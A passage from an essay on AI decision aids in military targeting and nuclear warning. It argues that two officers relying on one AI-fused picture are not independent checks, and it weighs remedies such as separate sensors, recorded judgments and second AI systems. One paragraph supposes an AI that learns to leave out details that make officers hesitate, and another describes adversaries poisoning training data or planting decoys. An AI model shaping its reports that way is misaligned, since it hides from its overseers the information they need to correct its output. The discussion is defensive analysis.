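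In *classification*, the software compares the object with examples it has learned from. It might give a probability of 55% for a missile launcher, 40% for a lorry and 5% for anything else, and the screen would show only the most likely label, "launcher". If the match had a 90% chance of being correct, and the 55% applies only if it was, the chance that the match was correct and the object is a launcher is 0.9 × 0.55, or just under 50%. The label doesn't show that the object could be a lorry or that the match could be wrong.

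*Ranking* puts the vehicle first among 40 possible targets because launchers matter more than trucks or depots. The rank reflects importance, but an officer can easily mistake it for certainty. It is also relative, so a weak candidate still comes first if the other 39 are weaker, and the officer may never look at those to find out.

Finally, a language model writes the summary: "Radar, imagery and multiple human sources indicate a missile launcher." Each phrase has some basis, but the radar showed only that something was moving, the camera image fitted a lorry nearly as well, and the human sources were one informant counted twice. The officer no longer has the source of each claim, which he would need to notice the double counting.

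Two officers who read this sentence get the same reason to approve the strike and no reason to object. The software could keep links to the original reports so that either officer could open the camera image and see the lorry, but with 36 seconds for each target, they would seldom have time.

### Three kinds of false picture

Some faults produce nonsense that a careful reader has reason to doubt, such as the shifting numbers of June 1980. Coherent false data, such as the simulated attack of November 1979, lacks this sign of error. The Minab entry was also coherent, because it had once been true.

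A second officer prevents a larger share of errors when a false picture looks odd than when it looks coherent. Suppose each officer, judging independently, accepts an odd-looking false picture 30% of the time and a coherent one 95% of the time. Both would accept the odd-looking picture 9% of the time, so the second officer prevents 70% of the errors the first would make alone. Both would accept the coherent one about 90% of the time, so the second officer prevents only about 5%.

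AI can turn the first kind of fault into the second. A language model given the corrupted counts of June 1980 might write a fluent paragraph about a large submarine attack and send the same paragraph to every command post. Podvig, who reconstructed those alarms, asks what would have happened if a sophisticated AI assessment had replaced the random numbers. He adds that calling NORAD might not have helped if its staff did not know how the software had reached its assessment.

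The answer probably depends on where the AI is used in the warning system. A written assessment would have removed two of the officers' reasons for disbelieving the warning, the illogical sequence and the disagreement between posts. The officers would still have seen the empty sensor displays if the sensor data reached each post by a separate route. If the AI had also processed those data, they would have had very little reason left to disbelieve the warning. But software that compared the warning with the sensor feeds could have detected the contradiction within seconds. Podvig thinks the technology may matter less than the design of the network and the assumptions behind it.

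*Deliberate falsification* is worse than either kind of accident, because someone chooses what the false picture shows and when it appears. In the earlier model, the chance of a faulty picture, q, was a fixed rate, such as one occasion in 100. But an enemy who can alter the data would wait for a crisis, when officers already expect an attack, and would check his forgery against what they know. He might feed false reports into a database, build decoys that the classifier misclassifies as launchers, or tamper with the examples it learns from. In each case he has to deceive only one machine, which then shows the result to both officers.

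The AI system could also be the source of the falsehood, even without anything like malice. If developers train a system to produce recommendations that officers approve, it may learn to leave out the details that make them hesitate, such as the 40% chance of a lorry. A system that pursued some aim of its own could do this more thoroughly. There is no public evidence that a military system has done either, but a two-person rule would offer little protection if one did. Both officers would consent honestly, but on grounds supplied by the same system, which would in effect have the power that the rule denies to any one person.

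A human adviser who briefed both officers would have similar power. But the officers could question him separately, and armed forces screen people for such work. A human adviser also briefs only a few people, whereas a fault in widely used software can mislead officers at many headquarters on the same day.

### What the promises of human control require

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement does not cover how those people should learn whether an attack is real, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would still have complied with it.

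American policy goes slightly further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning stage, but an officer who only reads an AI assessment and passes it on would meet that requirement. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires positive human actions. This policy protects the launch procedure but not the evidence behind the decision.

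For other weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, revised in 2023, calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Two officers who approved the same summary after 36 seconds could each claim to have exercised judgment. Target vetting comes closer to requiring independent grounds, because officials look at new imagery, but commanders may leave this step out.

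In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging human control over nuclear command systems that incorporate AI, over the opposition of several nuclear-armed states. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons mainly concern machines that attack without a person's approval. Like the national policies, these resolutions set out who must decide, and two officers relying on the same AI-produced information could comply with them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states still have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

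Nobody appears to have published a test of whether two officers, judging separately, would notice that an AI-fused picture was false. Most public figures for Maven are counts of users, targets and recommendations per hour. According to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but that figure is for the software without the people who check it. Bidders for the proposed warning engine must show that it is faster and more accurate than existing systems. The aid Skitka tested would have met a standard like that because it made individual students more accurate, but by an estimate from her data, it would not have made two students any less likely to both be wrong.

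## Ways to give the second officer independent grounds

The second officer can catch an error in the AI's account only if he knows something that did not come from that account. An armed force could give him data from another sensor, have him judge the evidence before he sees the AI's answer, run a second AI system alongside the first, or assign someone to argue against the AI's answer. Only the extra sensor adds new evidence, while the other measures change how the officers use the evidence they already have.

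### Data from a different sensor

One remedy is to have the first officer work from the merged picture while the second reads a separate display, fed by a different kind of sensor over a line that bypasses the merging software. If the picture shows missiles, the second officer looks for them on radar. The second officer has to determine only whether the sensor is working and whether it detects what the picture shows.

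The best evidence comes from 1979 and 1980, when American duty officers rejected NORAD's false displays mainly because of independent data like this. These were a handful of alarms, not experiments, so the size of the benefit has to be estimated.

In the earlier example, the picture was false on 1% of occasions, and two officers reading it were both wrong 0.49% of the time. Suppose the second officer instead uses a sensor display that is equally prone to faults, but its faults are unrelated to the picture's. Both officers are then wrong 0.0064% of the time, about 77 times less often.

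Much of this gain disappears if both streams pass through one AI model before reaching the officers. Suppose a tenth of the faults arise in that model and corrupt both displays at once. The joint error rate then rises to 0.054%, more than eight times the rate for separate streams, and the shared faults cause about 90% of the joint errors. An inspector could easily mistake this arrangement for dual phenomenology, because the officers would still sit at different consoles showing data from different sensors.

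A shared model can also do harm by hiding evidence against a launch. If satellites indicate a launch but radar detects nothing, software built to produce one consistent picture might treat the radar as degraded and show a launch with a slightly lower confidence score. Neither officer would then see the radar result, which was the most useful fact available. The second display therefore has to show the sensor's own readings, including that it was working and found nothing.

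No display is completely raw, since even a simple radar screen uses a threshold for what counts as a detection. The two displays must, however, share no software or database after the sensors. This requires paying for separate lines and having people who can read a sensor without an AI summary. A force that adopted AI to reduce its number of analysts would have to keep some of them and give them regular practice.

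Independent sensors leave an important source of error, because both officers can misinterpret accurate data. The missiles that Soviet forces fired from the Kuril Islands in March 1980 were real, so any working sensor of a suitable kind could have confirmed them. But the officers also had to work out where the missiles were going, and both could have misjudged that. For a fixed target, a recent photograph serves as a second sensor, but it might not settle a dispute about who uses an unmarked building.

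### A judgment before the machine's answer

An officer who sees the machine's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. To prevent this, a force can have each officer study the evidence, record a conclusion and his confidence in it, and only then see the AI's answer and his colleague's. He may change his mind, but his first answer stays on file. These records would also supply the separate answers needed to measure how correlated the officers' errors are.

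Forensic scientists use a similar method called *sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's print, so that the examiner doesn't see features in the first print only because they appear in the second. Blind verification, which the FBI promised after the Mayfield case, guards against the influence of a colleague's conclusion. A second officer with an AI aid needs protection from the influence of both the AI's output and the first officer's conclusion.

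In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested whether a team should talk before or after it sees AI advice. Master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with help from a mock AI whose answers the researchers had written in advance. The AI was right on 13 puzzles, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust.

Everyone first spent a minute answering the puzzle alone. "Group-first" teams then discussed it for a minute, gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and had another minute to decide. "AI-first" teams saw the advice straight after their private answers and had two minutes to discuss it.

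| Correct answers | AI-first teams | Group-first teams |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers, combined by confidence | 57.9% | 50.0% |
| After discussion, before the AI's advice | Not applicable | 57.9% |
| Final answers | 78.9% | 75.0% |

These results can't establish whether the AI-first or the group-first method is better. The AI-first teams finished ahead by less than one puzzle per team, and they had also started ahead. The sample was tiny. The article mentions six teams of four, but its totals imply three AI-first teams and four group-first teams.

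The group-first teams showed less automation bias, which Natali and colleagues defined as abandoning a right answer for a wrong one after bad advice. They also kept more of their own wrong answers when the advice was good. Both results are what we would expect if early discussion makes people rely less on the AI, but each team saw only six wrong answers from it. The study also measured changes from different starting points, the team's decision in group-first teams and the members' combined private answers in AI-first teams, so some of the apparent automation bias in AI-first teams may have come from discussion. Every participant answered privately first, so the experiment cannot show how much the private answers themselves helped.

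In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a programme that adds AI can also choose whether to show its findings to both of them, one or neither. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the AI overlooks 10% of tumours. Of the tumours it marks, a reader who sees the marks misses 5% and a reader without the AI misses 20%. Of the tumours it overlooks, a reader who sees its reassuring result misses 50% and a reader without it misses 30%. The readers work separately, and either can call the patient back.

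| Who sees the AI's output | Tumours missed when the AI is right | Tumours missed when the AI is wrong | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers | 0.25% | 25% | 2.7% |
| One reader | 1% | 15% | 2.4% |
| Neither reader | 4% | 9% | 4.5% |

Showing the AI's output to one reader works best here. If the AI overlooked only 2% of tumours, showing it to both readers would work best overall, but the pair would still miss 25% of the tumours the AI overlooked. A screening study that counted only the total cancers found would not show this. To be useful for a two-person rule, a study has to report who saw the AI's output and give separate results for the cases the AI got wrong. A false nuclear alarm is one of those cases, which is a reason to withhold the AI's answer from at least one officer until he has recorded his own.

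Judging first takes little time, but the officer needs evidence to judge. If both officers have only the fused picture, recording their views separately stops one from copying the other but doesn't correct errors in the picture. In the earlier example, separate recording lowered the joint error rate only from 0.63% to 0.49%.

### A second AI system

Each officer could use a different AI system to analyse the same sensor data. This helps to the extent that the systems fail on different occasions. Engineers once assumed that separately written programs would do so, and some built safety systems on that assumption.

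In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on a missile-warning problem. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment.

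Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 shared failures. A gap that large could not plausibly be chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

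The shared faults arose because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and capable people working alone make mistakes on the same parts. Programs from both universities had these faults, which did not come from copying or from one university's teaching. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is zero, or if it is 180 degrees because the chosen point lies between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the second case. The omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

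Advocates of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed their work. They had said from the start that their result applied to one problem, and that using several programs could still improve reliability, though by less than independence would predict.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), and their results support both halves of that conclusion. They gave the agents the original specification, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared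 failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one. About two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures, while the rest averaged about 416, slightly more than a single program, so a buyer who picked three programs at random would have about one chance in three of getting no benefit.

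Testing can reveal dependence like this when failures are fairly common, but Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that it cannot prove independence for systems that almost never fail. Two independent systems that each fail once in a million cases would fail together once in a trillion. At one test per second, the first joint failure would take more than 30,000 years on average to appear.

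### How often language models share errors

Researchers measure shared error between language models in several ways, which are easy to confuse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

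Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the two most accurate systems may therefore be a poor way to get independent assessments.

The measure that Kim and colleagues used says how similar the mistakes are, not how often both models make one. For the question "Is this an attack?" it would be useless, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

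CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. For equally accurate models giving plain yes-or-no answers, CAPA equals the error correlation ρ from the earlier formula. For other questions, it also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

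Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA, even when the models came from different developers. When models marked other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A second AI that reviews the first one's assessment could therefore be most lenient about the errors it tends to make itself.

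Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the small models were right about 66% of the time.

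These figures allow a rough comparison of possible pairs.

| Pair of systems | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One leading model and one small model | 3.6% | 35% |
| Two leading models, if they were independent | 0.6% | 15% |

Pairing a leading model with a small, weaker one leaves fewer cases where both are wrong than pairing it with a second leading model, even though the small model is wrong a third of the time. However, the two systems disagree on about one case in three, and most of those disagreements are the small model's mistakes. Officers who saw this every day would soon ignore the disagreements. A useful second system would need to be accurate and make different errors from the first, but at present more accurate systems tend to make more similar errors.

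Adding more AI systems does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. The estimate is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can understate how often a large group of systems will all fail together.

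None of these tests involved missile tracks, so their numbers do not apply to a warning centre, though the causes might. Nobody has real data from a mass nuclear attack, so two companies building warning software would probably have to train it on simulations, perhaps the same ones. Both systems would also use data from the same satellites. To make the second system worth its cost, a force should give it different sensors and training data, and test the pair on planted false pictures before relying on it. It should also hide the first system's answer from the second. Earlier research cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that language models tend to conform to answers they are shown, so seeing the first answer can bias a second AI's check, just as it can bias a nurse's.

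### An assigned critic

A group can also assign one member, the *devil's advocate*, to argue against whatever the others favour. People in this role often argue without conviction and may worry about their standing with colleagues. A language model has no career to protect, so it might do the job better.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, with 350 people in 120 groups. As in their earlier study, the groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a predictive program. Each person first made a private prediction. In four of the five conditions, the language model GPT-3.5 then argued against either the program's advice or the group's majority view. It either posted three objections at the start of the discussion or took part throughout.

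Groups with a critic that opposed the program throughout the discussion made more accurate decisions than groups without one. The gain was at most about seven percentage points on a typical case and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers compared four kinds of critic with the control group on three main measures. With 12 comparisons, there is nearly an even chance that at least one would reach significance by chance.

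No version significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of wrong advice, a reduction that a two-person rule needs. The researchers had trained the program on biased data, so it did especially badly on one group of defendants, getting only 37.5% of those cases right. The critics did not reliably help with those cases either. The most active critic also made participants less satisfied. They rated their own performance lowest, although it was the best, and some stopped listening when the critic repeated itself.

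The weakness may lie in the critic's role. A critic that opposes every recommendation will object to both true and false warnings, so its objection is no evidence either way. Only its arguments can help, and the GPT-3.5 critic had no more facts about the defendants than the group did. Current models argue much better, so they could expose more errors, but they could also persuade officers to dismiss a correct warning. A critic with access to the original sensor reports would be more valuable because it could point to a particular missing detection.

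### A missile warning with four minutes to decide

Suppose an AI-fused display shows 60 missiles rising from submarines in the Atlantic, and two officers have four minutes to tell their commander whether they confirm an attack. One officer has that display, while the other has direct feeds from the infrared satellites and a coastal radar.

| Remedy | Work before the alarm | Time needed during the alarm | Whether it fits |
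|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | Install the line and train the officer | Seconds to read, once the missiles should be in view | Yes |
| Recorded judgment | Give each officer evidence besides the AI's answer | Perhaps 20 seconds for a yes or no and a confidence level | Yes |
| Second AI system | Build it on different data and test the pair | Seconds to run, much longer to settle a disagreement | Only with a rule for disagreement |
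| Assigned critic | Write one standard question | Half a minute for the question, several minutes for a debate | Only as a question |

The times for the officers are estimates, but experience supports the top row. In November 1979, officials found within 60 seconds that there were no real detections. The puzzle experiment is a rough guide for the next row, since its three stages took three minutes in all, for problems harder to state than "Do you see missiles?"

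The officer with the radar also has to know when a blank screen becomes evidence against an attack. Suppose the radar would have no chance of detecting an attack within 30 seconds, a 50% chance within two minutes and a 99% chance within four. A blank screen would leave the odds of an attack unchanged at 30 seconds, halve them at two minutes and divide them by 100 at four. The display could show the expected detection time next to the radar feed, so that the officer doesn't rely on a blank screen too early or overlook it later. If the missiles were launched from distant land bases, the radar screen would be blank for the whole four minutes whether or not the attack was real. The officer would then have only the direct satellite feed, which would still contain an error like the one Petrov faced.

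Four minutes is enough time for one fixed question, though not for a debate, and planners can write that question into the checklist years ahead: "Which working sensor should have detected this by now and has not?" It directs both officers to the evidence most likely to expose a false picture. The answer would also be different in a real attack, whereas a critic that always objects would object either way.

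If the officers or the two AI systems still disagree, they need a rule that does not rely on the AI to break the tie. Knight and Leveson describe two civilian examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, leaving the crew with backup procedures. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. In a warning centre, the officers could report "unconfirmed" and state what each of them had seen. Unlike stopping a train, which is usually safe, this could endanger the country by delaying its response to a real attack.

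### The cost of waiting

That difficulty is the main objection to independent checks. Requiring more agreement makes a missed attack more likely, as the earlier calculation showed, and it also takes minutes, which may be too long for bombers on a runway. If a response needs confirmation from two kinds of sensor, an enemy could block it by blinding only one of them. A force could treat the sudden loss of a sensor as a warning sign, but sensors also fail by accident, so the independent check would then become another source of false alarms.

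Defenders of the checks can reply that a response is usually a series of steps, and that some can be undone. In June 1980 SAC's crews started their engines and later shut them down. Let C be the cost of taking a step when there is no attack, and L the loss from failing to take it when there is one. If p is the probability of an attack, the step is worth taking when:

p/(1 − p) > C/L

Suppose losing the bombers on the ground would be 100,000 times as bad as a needless engine start. Crews should then start the engines whenever the odds of an attack exceed one in 100,000. A launch would require odds better than one in two, even if failing to launch during a real attack were as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. In the earlier example, a convincing picture raised the odds from one in a million to one in 100. Those odds would justify starting the engines at once but would be far too low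 to justify a launch.

A force could therefore let one officer order reversible steps from the fused picture alone, and require two officers with independent grounds for irreversible ones. The bombers would lose no time while the second officer checked his radar. After June 1980, SAC adopted a stricter rule that called for a comparison with the sensors before even the first alert under most conditions. That seems reasonable where the comparison takes less than a minute, because even a reversible step can wear out crews and alarm the other side.

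The steps also have to be separate in practice, each with its own decision and its own way to stop. They were not separate on 3 June 1980, when an airborne command post took off after NORAD had already ruled out a threat. Without that separation, an early alert meant to allow time for checking can instead move the force closer to a launch.

This reply works less well for some weapons than for others. Bombers can take off and turn back, but nobody can recall a silo-based ballistic missile after launch, and a force that expects to lose its silos gains little time from early preparations. Submarines at sea can usually wait, because an attack on their country does not destroy them. Targeting decisions are often even less urgent. A mobile launcher may drive away while an officer looks for a second source, but a building that has been in a target database for years will still be there after he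 finds a recent photograph.
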